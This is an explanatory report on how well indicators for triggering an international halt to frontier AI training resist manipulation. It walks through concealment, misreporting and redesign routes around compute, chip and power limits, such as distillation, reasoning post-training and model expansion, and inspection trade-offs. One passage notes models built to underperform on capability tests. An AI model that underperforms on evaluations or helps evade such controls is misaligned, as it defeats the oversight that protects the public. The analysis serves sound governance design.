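# How well different triggers for halting AI training resist manipulation

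## What would set off a halt to AI training, and which indicators have been proposed?

A conditional halt is an agreement among states to stop training the most advanced AI models if some measurable quantity passes a set limit. Training is the stage in which a company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters, or internal numbers, until its predictions improve. Most of a model's abilities come from this stage, which occupies thousands of specialized chips for months for the most capable ("frontier") models. States that worry about where training leads but don't want to stop now could agree in advance on what would make them stop.

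An agreement to halt AI training needs an indicator, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for dangerous capability, and a trigger, which is a rule that sets off a consequence when the indicator passes a set limit. The consequence may be the halt itself or something milder, such as an inspection. The six main candidates for the indicator are the computation that goes into a model, the chips an actor holds, the electricity the actor uses, the money it spends, the size of the model, and the model's scores on tests of ability.

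A halt to AI training could begin immediately and unconditionally, at an official's discretion, or when an indicator crosses a threshold fixed in advance. A fixed threshold avoids an argument in the middle of a crisis, when each party would suspect the other of calling a halt for its own gain. But it also gives anyone who wants to continue a known figure to stay under. The main question about any indicator is therefore whether an actor can hold it down while dangerous work continues.

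### The position in December 2026

No international trigger for halting AI training is in force, though researchers have proposed treaty limits. The closest thing to a forum for negotiating one is a dialogue that the United States and China announced in late September. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "AI Dialogue". In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another round in or by November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

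Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent reported an understanding that humans must take part in any major military decision. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding does not cover training, and it lacks the monitoring that a halt would need most.

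Trump's position is unclear. He told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), but VOA quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation". The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and its Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that November. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards as human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment and public benefit, none of which is a limit on training. Chatham House's *How the UK should push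 for safer AI* (2026) notes that Britain needs the support of Washington and Beijing.

In July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged companies to slow frontier development, and other major developers backed him. In a November 30 essay, described in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of models too powerful to contain easily, and to stop developers for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors. He still regards a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As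 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), which also quotes critics who want an outright ban on superintelligent systems.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared the same day, contains the proposal from a frontier developer that most resembles a conditional halt. Progress would stop by default at each of a series of capability thresholds and continue only with proof that sufficient safeguards are in place. OpenAI gives no figure for the first threshold and accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgment.

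AI companies have already halted training, but they decided for themselves when to do so. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A shared trigger would address that complaint if outsiders could check it.

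### Why use a stand-in for danger?

It would be simpler to base the agreement on danger itself and stop training when the risk gets too high. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes US regulations that include a pause, minimum shares of computing power that companies must devote to serving customers and to safety research, and a cap on the capability of models that companies may use to automate their own research. It calls all of these "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk. Its preferred regime, if it could be run well, is a maximum level of risk enforced by independent assessors, such as less than 1% existential risk per month.

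They also acknowledge that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the regime less robust against a malicious or incompetent government. Risk assessments are much easier to dispute than chip counts. The problem is probably worse between rival states, because each would have to accept the judgment of assessors it may not trust about whether its most secret projects could cause a harm that has not yet occurred.

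Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is only an indirect indicator of what the model can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, explains the link through scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and the model's error on data it has not seen. That error, called the loss, falls fairly smoothly as compute rises, but practical abilities improve less predictably. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 x 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring and think the underlying improvement is gradual. The article responds that all-or-nothing results are often the ones people care about. That seems right for a safety limit, because a model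 that can complete a dangerous task poses a different risk from one that almost can.

A fixed compute limit also corresponds to more capability over time, because algorithms improve. The same article cites research which found that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of doubling the compute budget every nine months. It concludes that regulators should treat a compute threshold as a filter that prompts further scrutiny, and should have a way to update it.

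There is a strong case for tying a halt to the physical inputs to training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe that data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and easy to share. Chips are physical objects, a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them, and large-scale training often requires thousands of them in a data center that uses a great deal of power. A developer can also estimate the compute for a run before starting it, but nobody can test the model until it exists.

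### The six indicators

- Training compute. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. This is the indicator that lawmakers have used so far, in the EU's AI Act and in a US executive order that President Trump has since revoked.
- Chips. A limit could apply to all the AI chips an actor holds or to the largest cluster, meaning a set of chips linked so that they can work on one training run. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity.
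- Power. This is the electricity that a data center draws at a given moment, in megawatts.
- Spending. The figure could cover the cost of one training run or an actor's whole outlay on AI development in a year.
- Model size. The usual measure is the number of parameters.
- Capability evaluations. These are tests of what a model can do, such as completing a long software task. Lifland and colleagues suggest a single combined metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests in the mix so that companies find it harder to game.

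OpenAI proposes a less familiar measure of capability, perplexity, to be used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI describes perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity should change as smoothly as the loss does, which makes it easier to set a threshold. Like the loss, it is only loosely connected to particular abilities, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations beside it.

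### One training run in six measures

To compare the indicators, suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) in 90 days. The figures below use round assumptions, and real projects will differ.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume 40% utilization, meaning that the run achieves 40% of that peak speed. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. Each chip then contributes

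10^15 x 0.4 x 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 x 10^21 FLOP,

and 10^26 divided by that figure is about 32,000 chips. Utilization matters a good deal here: at 30% the developer would need about 43,000 chips, and at 50% about 26,000.

If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, about half for the chip itself and the rest for servers, networking and cooling, the cluster draws about 45 megawatts. If the developer rents its chips at $2 an hour, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million, excluding salaries, data, failed experiments and any training after the main run.

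Two rules of thumb for language models give the model size that corresponds to 10^26 operations of training compute. The first puts training compute at 6 x parameters x training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter for the prediction and about four more for working out the correction. The second sets the number of training tokens at 20 per parameter. For a model with N parameters, 6 x N x 20N = 120N² = 10^26, so N is about 0.9 trillion and the training data is about 18 trillion tokens. The second rule is a design choice that developers are free to ignore. With 100 tokens per parameter, the same compute would yield a model of about 0.4 trillion parameters.

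An evaluation score can't be calculated from compute alone, because a model's abilities also depend on its training methods and data. The developer has to train the model and test it.

Now let the developer take two years over the same run, with every other assumption unchanged.

| Quantity | 90-day run | Two-year run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Chip rental | about $140 million | about $140 million |
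| Electricity consumed | about 97 gigawatt-hours | about 97 gigawatt-hours |
| Parameters | about 0.9 trillion | about 0.9 trillion |
| Chips in use | about 32,000 | about 4,000 |
| Power drawn | about 45 megawatts | about 5.5 megawatts |

Compute, rental cost and electricity consumed are totals that accumulate over a training run and come out the same however long it lasts. Power is a rate, and the number of chips in use behaves like one because it determines how many operations the cluster can perform each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to its speed. A slow car can cover any distance given enough time. Similarly, a limit of 10 megawatts would stop the 90-day run but not the two-year run, while a limit just under 10^26 FLOP would apply to both.

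Spending gives a clear total for a training run only if the developer rents its hardware. A developer that buys its chips needs an eighth as many to train eight times more slowly, so it spends much less at the start.

Total computation is harder to observe. An inspector can count chips and read an electricity meter during a visit, but has to rely on records to learn how many operations those chips performed over the previous eighteen months, and for which model.

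Training slowly also has a drawback. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, it will improve roughly sixfold in two years. A developer who spent those two years on one training run without updating its methods would end up with a model that a newcomer could match with about a sixth of the compute.

Stretching out a training run to stay under a limit on chips or power also helps less as the run grows. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the example, would occupy about 400,000 chips even over two years. Three Berkeley academics who support a global pause give a similar order of magnitude in Mint, estimating that going significantly beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They concede that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

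## How can one compare indicators for resistance to manipulation?

An indicator may resist one kind of manipulation well and another badly. A developer can stay under a 10-megawatt limit by spreading a 90-day training run over two years, and better inspectors would not help because the developer has hidden nothing. Another developer might instead hide a second cluster in an undeclared building.

### Concealment, misreporting and redesign

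An actor can defeat an indicator in three ways. It can conceal the activity so that no outsider measures it. It can misreport the activity, giving inspectors who know about it a false figure or description, as when two firms declare halves of one training run as unrelated projects. Or it can redesign the project so that the indicator actually stays under its limit while most of the capability remains, as in the two-year run.

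*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives examples of the same behavior in more ordinary settings. After a census asked about flat-screen televisions, households underreported owning them by 16% in a follow-up survey, to look poorer. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula for a welfare program, there were anecdotes of families hiding assets and borrowing children. Firms spend many millions of dollars a year reworking their websites to rank higher in search results.

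Inspectors counter concealment by finding hidden sites, and misreporting by comparing records, such as usage logs and chip inventories. Neither method helps against redesign, because the records are all accurate. The parties instead have to change the rule or choose an indicator that falls only when the capability falls.

Ordinary gains in algorithmic efficiency can look from the outside like redesign to evade a compute limit, but they occur whether or not anyone has set one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, regards them as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction helps in deciding whom to punish, since a treaty can penalize a hidden cluster but hardly a better algorithm. It doesn't help in judging the danger, because the resulting model is the same. If efficiency keeps doubling every nine months,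 a limit of 10^26 FLOP will, after three years, permit a model that would have taken 1.6 x 10^27 FLOP at the start. The parties would then have to lower the limit even if nobody had broken it.

Drift and redesign would also be harder to tell apart under an actual agreement. A limit on compute gives every developer an extra reason to work on efficiency, so some of the later progress would be a response to the limit.

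### Five yardsticks

- Evasion cost. This is the extra money, time and lost capability that an actor accepts to keep the indicator under its limit.
- Share of capability kept. A developer that stays under a limit by training a much weaker model has done most of what the agreement wanted.
- Chance of detection. Timing matters here as much as certainty. Proof that arrives after the model is finished comes too late for a halt.
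- False alarms. These set a lower bound on the limit, because a very low one would catch more evaders but would also stop a lot of harmless work.
- Advance knowledge. Some indicators have a value that a developer can state before training starts, and others have none until the model exists.

False alarms deserve more attention than they usually get, because real violations will probably be rare. Suppose 200 data centers are large enough to matter and two of them break the limit. A check that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag about two violators and ten innocent operators. Since most of the flagged operators would be innocent, it is tolerable to inspect them all but not to halt their training.

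### When does evasion pay?

Evasion pays when

gain from the capability kept > evasion cost + (chance of detection x penalty).

Lost capability already reduces the left-hand side, so the evasion cost on the right should include only money and time.

Suppose a model above the limit would be worth $10 billion to a developer. Evasion would cost $1 billion and preserve 60% of that value, or $6 billion, and the penalty for getting caught is $20 billion. Evasion is then profitable as long as the chance of detection is below 25%, because 1 + 0.25 x 20 = 6. If evasion preserved only 20% of the value, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to deter the developer.

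This assumes that a developer keeps its model after inspectors catch it. If inspectors catch the developer early enough to stop the run, it also loses the $6 billion, and the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 25% to about 19%. Early detection therefore partly substitutes for a larger penalty, which is useful between states, where large penalties are hard to impose.

The figures are invented, and a state's real gain may be impossible to quantify sensibly. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American website on defense and foreign policy, considers the possibility that a large enough lead in frontier AI gives a lasting and decisive advantage. The leading state would then have no reason to accept monitoring. In terms of the condition above, its gain would outweigh any realistic penalty.

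The gain from evasion also depends on what the trigger sets off. Evading a limit that only requires a developer to notify a regulator and test its model saves some trouble and perhaps a delay, while evading a limit that stops the project saves the whole project. Developers may therefore leave an indicator alone while it triggers reporting but work hard to get around it once it triggers a halt. For example, compliance with the EU's reporting rules would be weak evidence that the same indicator would resist manipulation in a treaty that used it to halt training.

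### A first ranking of eleven metrics

Heim and Koessler rated eleven metrics on seven features. Four of the features bear most directly on manipulation.

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Difficulty of circumvention | Externally verifiable | Measurable before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture and training algorithm | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | Medium | High | Yes |
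| Amount and quality of training data | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | Yes |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Loss | Medium to high | High | Medium | No |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Low to medium | Medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | Medium | No |
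| Applications | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Sometimes |
| Risk estimates | High | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Harm | High | Medium | Medium | No |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, and harm is damage that has already happened. The metrics that track risk most closely tend to be harder for outsiders to check or impossible to measure in advance. Training compute tracks risk only moderately well, but it is the only metric with the best rating in all three other columns.

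Parameter count gets a medium rating for difficulty of circumvention, partly because developers can remove parameters after training without necessarily making the model less capable. Capability evaluations rate lower because companies can choose which tests to run, or build models that do poorly on a test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure.

Loss and training compute get the same high rating for resistance to manipulation, but loss gets a better one for correlation with risk. This supports OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss. However, a perplexity trigger could only stop a developer from continuing a run, not from starting one.

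Heim and Koessler call the table a "first-pass ranking". It reflects their own judgment and covers only three of the six indicators proposed for a halt, leaving out chips, power and spending.

The high rating for training compute also depends on a narrow meaning of circumvention. Heim and Koessler ask whether a developer can use less compute without losing capability, and for a given model architecture and training algorithm the answer is clearly no. But a developer that redesigns its project can change both. The rating also doesn't cover concealment, since hiding a cluster doesn't change the relationship between compute and capability. The column on external verification comes closer to addressing concealment.

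They also made the ranking for a milder purpose than triggering a halt. They too treat a compute threshold as a filter, and they advise regulators to attach less costly and less final requirements to cruder proxies for risk. A halt is among the most costly and final requirements, so by their rule compute alone should not trigger one, however well it scores in the table.

### Measuring what manipulation costs

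Ratings like these could in principle be based on measurements. A field experiment that Björkegren and colleagues ran with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya shows how. Lenders there use apps that base loan decisions on how applicants use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to game them. The researchers built a similar app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, from the number of texts sent to battery charging, and paid small rewards instead of making loans.

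In some weeks participants had no reason to change their behavior, and in others the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Comparing the two kinds of week shows how much a given payment changes that behavior.

The researchers assumed that the cost of changing a behavior rises with the square of the change. If a person would naturally send x0 texts and sends x instead, the cost is ½c(x - x0)^2, where c measures how hard that behavior is to change. Someone who earns b cents per text then does best by sending x = x0 + b/c. If c is twice as large, the same payment changes the behavior half as much.

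*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a revised version of the paper, puts c at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. Paying people one cent per text or call would therefore bring about 29 more texts or two more calls in a week. Receiving calls was more than twice as hard to change as making them, presumably because it takes someone else's cooperation, but there was almost no such difference for texts. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times more strongly to payment than the number of people they called during working hours, though this ratio is rough because the estimate for texts has a wide margin of error.

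The last stage tested whole formulas. The app used a formula to guess whether someone was, for instance, a high earner, and paid them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) based on that guess. The standard formula relied on the behaviors that had best predicted the answer when nobody had a reason to game it. A robust formula gave less weight to behaviors that people could change easily. Some participants saw the formula, while others knew only what the app was trying to guess.

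Disclosure raised the standard formula's average error from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23%. The robust formula's error under disclosure was $4.13, 9.3% above the standard formula's error under secrecy. The 2020 version of the paper put that gap at about 8%. On data from weeks without incentives, the robust formula was only about 2% less accurate than the standard one.

These results suggest that the most accurate indicator on past data may not be the best one to write into a rule, and that it can be worth giving up a little accuracy for an indicator that is hard to change. Participants' behavior moved in the rewarded direction in 75.4% of the researchers' estimates when they could see the formula, but in 38.5% when they knew only the goal. A treaty can't rely on this kind of secrecy, because its parties negotiate the limit themselves and any evader will know the exact number.

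It also seems unwise to count on repairing a trigger after each evasion. In one simulation, Björkegren and colleagues re-estimated a formula every time people had learned to game it. The formula alternated between two bad versions, with average squared errors of roughly 4,200 and 1,500. A formula that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of about 7. They chose the simulation to show how retraining can fail, and in other cases the process settles down. Enforcement can also teach people how to evade the rules. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on Chilean fish vendors, who responded to stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish by learning how the rules worked and undermining them more effectively.

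Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether asking people about the cost of changing their behavior would have worked as well as measuring it in an experiment. For seven behaviors, the measured cost ranged from 0.035 to 3.47, a factor of about 100, while answers to hypothetical survey questions put all seven between 3.8 and 5.9. According to their model, a formula based on the survey answers would still have achieved about four-fifths of the available improvement in predicting income, but none in predicting intelligence. Analysts' ratings of AI indicators resemble the survey more than the experiment. They may be good enough to pick a sensible trigger, but they are weak evidence that evasion would cost ten times more under one indicator than another.

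These results carry over only in part. The app recorded phone use automatically, so participants had little opportunity to conceal or misreport it. The experiment therefore measured almost only redesign, which carried no penalty. Average payouts were under $4, and phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income to begin with. For states and large firms, costs probably don't rise smoothly with the size of the change. Hiding a data center takes a large investment before it yields anything, and hiding a second one may be cheaper.

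In the study of phone users, a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behavior as one at the 10th. Such differences may matter more for states. If everyone evaded equally well, the rule-maker could correct for it by moving the limit. With unequal ability, a limit low enough to stop the best evader would also stop honest parties well short of anything dangerous. A government that controls its own power grid and can order its companies to keep quiet would presumably be among the best evaders.

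Since nobody can randomly assign incentives to states, the closest substitute is probably to watch how firms react to existing rules, as chip makers have reacted to export limits.

### Better checks expose more secrets

Closer inspection of a rival's data centers can make evasion unprofitable by raising the chance of detection, but it also reveals more than whether the rival is complying. The article in War on the Rocks compares this problem to early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so verification required site visits, which also gave the other side a chance to spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations.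 The two governments also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

As a rough calculation for AI, suppose any of ten data centers could host a secret 90-day training run, and inspectors choose the site and the day at random. Each visit has a one-in-ten chance of being at the right site and about a one-in-four chance of falling during the run, so it has about a 2.5% chance of catching the run. Three visits a year would catch it about 7% of the time and seven about 16%, both below the 25% needed to deter the developer with $6 billion to gain. If other evidence had already led inspectors to the right site, three visits would catch the run 57% of the time and seven 86%. So the dispute over three or seven visits might matter less than whether the parties can agree on monitoring that helps inspectors find the right site.

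That monitoring can also expose sensitive information. To confirm that a training run stayed under a limit, an inspector might want to know how many chips a site holds, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The article points out that a rival could use the same information to work out how quickly the state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Even a series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better analysis, some of it done by AI, would let the rival learn more from the same data, including data it stored years earlier. Advances in verification can therefore make a state less willing to accept monitoring.

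How bad this is depends on the technology. The article cites the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare fixed missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stationary and distinctive. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. A frontier cluster falls somewhere in between. It is a large industrial site that draws a lot of power, but the same chips can serve customers, scientists and the military.

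Heim and Koessler are more optimistic. They think companies that rent out computing power can verify how much a developer used without seeing the model or its training data, and they count this as an advantage of compute over capability evaluations. The two positions can be reconciled, because how much a compute total reveals depends on who receives it. A cloud company gives away little when it confirms a customer's total to a domestic regulator, but a rival intelligence service can combine the same total with satellite images, hiring records and scientific publications to learn more.

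The article proposes a solution it calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this would work for frontier computing when the adversary is a state.

It also concerns a milder agreement than a halt. The two sides would declare large training runs in advance and could then carry on with them, so a violation would deprive the other side of some warning but would not break a ban. In a halt, each side would want more certainty about the other and would have more reason to hide. The choice of indicator can ease that conflict somewhat. An inspector can count chips without learning what they compute, but a capability evaluation requires access to the model itself, which a state would least like to show a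 rival.

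## How hard is it to stay under a limit on training compute?

Developers can stay under a limit on training compute by changing their methods, which Heim and Koessler's high rating does not take into account. Developers can also use computation that may never be officially counted, such as the computation that went into an older model.

### The limits in law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That threshold was still in force in September 2026, when Ansari (2026) listed the main compute limits in *Beyond Training*. The European Commission can revise it without a new law, according to the law firm Freshfields. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines for counting compute, with an annex on training compute and a section on later updates (European Commission, 2025).

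Crossing the EU limit has fairly mild consequences. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and must explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Freshfields notes that the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can then argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). A rule that halted training could hardly allow the same appeal, because the developer would have to train the model to show what it can do.

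California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires transparency from frontier developers, uses a limit of 10^26 operations. US Executive Order 14110 used the same limit for reporting until it was revoked in January 2025. Neither limit requires developers to stop a training run.

### Why staying under the limit should cost capability

The basic case for a compute limit is that evasion defeats itself, because less compute gives a weaker model.

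*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a simplified scaling law in which a model's loss is proportional to C^-0.15, where C is training compute. Under this law, halving the compute raises the loss by about 11%. A developer that wanted to train with 10^27 FLOP but stopped at 10^26 would end up with a loss about 41% higher.

The formula describes one training method and one measure of performance. Developers now get a good deal of capability in other ways, which the formula doesn't cover.

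### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Developers train a language model in a main run, called pre-training, and then refine it in post-training. An important post-training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in a post written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter that pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act.

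The clearest example of the change is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch believes OpenAI built it on an earlier model, GPT-4o, using extra compute that was probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 at its highest setting. On the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. By the formula above, 10% more pre-training compute would have lowered the loss by about 1.4%.

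OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, so the 10% is an informed guess. Part of the gain also comes from letting o1 compute for longer when it answers. But the Chinese company DeepSeek also raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71% with reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. If the estimate is right, a limit set between the two amounts would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model.

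The main problem with a limit on training compute is that every operation counts the same. An operation spent on reasoning training can add far more capability than one spent on further pre-training, so two models with equal totals may differ widely in capability. Leaving post-training out of the count is a smaller problem. The EU count covers all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on selected data. SB 53 explicitly includes reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos find the executive order unclear on fine-tuning, while Epoch reads its count as the sum of pre-training and post-training.

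Exempting small amounts of post-training would make this worse. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, to spare the many people who lightly adapt existing models. One website alone hosts more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. They reason that the smallest drop in loss that stands out from noise is about 2%, which by their formula takes 0.98^(-1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. But this result is about pre-training. The reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably used less than 15%, so the exemption would have left it out.

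The mismatch between training compute and capability may shrink. Epoch reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, reasoning training can't remain a small share of the total for long, and once it is a large share, developers will find it harder to gain much capability with few operations. But Epoch warns that if the high returns from reasoning training persist at larger scale, a future model could far exceed the capabilities a limit was meant to catch while using a fraction of the compute.

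Reward models, separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning, are a smaller gap. Epoch says current rules miss the compute spent on them. OpenAI researchers credited them in part for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU's wording seems broad enough to cover them, but doesn't mention them.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a student model that used 50 times less compute than its teacher, but their general upper estimate is a tenfold saving. On that estimate, a student trained with 10^25 FLOP could match a model trained with 10^26.

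Producing a student model takes compute for training the teacher, generating the teacher's outputs, and training the student itself. According to Epoch, current policies typically count only the student's own training. The EU guidelines go a little further because, as Technology's Legal Edge explains, a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it is based on did. But the threshold for general-purpose status is much lower than the one for systemic risk.

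If nobody may train above the limit, nobody can lawfully produce a stronger teacher model, so distillation helps developers catch up with existing models more than it helps them get ahead. In experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, reusing an earlier agent cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the goal was to match it, but only 2 to 5 when the goal was to surpass it. It isn't clear that the same ratio holds for large language models.

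A developer might also secretly train a teacher model above the limit and release only the student. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that catching this depends on whether regulators check models that never reach the public. Of the routes in this section, this one most clearly requires breaking the limit.

They suggest two remedies. A student model could fall under the rules whenever its teacher exceeded the limit, or the limit could be ten times lower for distilled models. Either might suit a reporting rule. In a halt, the first would also stop harmless work, because companies routinely distill their largest models into cheap ones for customers, as Meta did with the mid-sized and small Llama 4 models. It might be better to require only an inspection when the teacher exceeds the limit.

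Synthetic data is text or other material that one model generates to train another. The EU's count of training compute includes generating this data, the executive order's did not, and SB 53's definition doesn't mention it. Including it doesn't change the total much. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the data with GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as the pre-training budget, which Epoch considers an extreme case. Most of what phi-4 gained from GPT-4o presumably came from GPT-4o's own training, which no count of phi-4's compute would include.

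Newer uses of compute are harder to count. For example, the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to generate whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and grading criteria.

### Building on an existing model

If a law counted each stage of training separately, a developer could train a model with 6 x 10^25 FLOP, continue with another 6 x 10^25, and never cross a limit of 10^26. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had roughly this gap because it counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26. SB 53 closes the gap by adding the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run, and the EU closes it by counting cumulative compute. The executive order left unclear whether the stages should be added together.

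Companies might also stay under a limit by passing a model from one to another. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original took 9 x 10^24 FLOP and the modification 2.9 x 10^24, the total would be 1.19 x 10^25, which is above the EU limit, but neither company would seem to have crossed it. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission might decide otherwise. A treaty could avoid the problem by counting all the compute used to train a model, whichever company used it.

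Counting compute cumulatively doesn't stop developers from using model expansion to stay under a limit. In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. In published experiments, this saved 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train from scratch. In one experiment, the expanded model needed about half the usual compute, even counting the small starting model, which accounted for only 1% of the total. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose lower limits for expanded models, 5 x 10^25 or even 2 x 10^25 FLOP where the ordinary limit is 10^26.

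### More computation at use

A trained model also uses compute each time it answers a request, which is called inference. A developer can improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute on a request gives the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. Gains usually level off after that, but in mathematics and coding they continue, and 100,000 to a million times the inference compute makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. They acknowledge that these estimates come from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

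The compute this route takes depends on how much the developer wants to use the model. By the rules of thumb from the earlier example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 90 billion parameters and needs roughly 2 x 10^11 FLOP per token, while a model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs about 2 x 10^12. If the smaller model matches the larger one by using 1,000 times its normal compute, each token of a finished answer takes 2 x 10^14 FLOP, a hundred times what the larger model would have used. The extra compute cancels out the saving on training after about 500 billion tokens, or 500 million answers of 1,000 tokens each.

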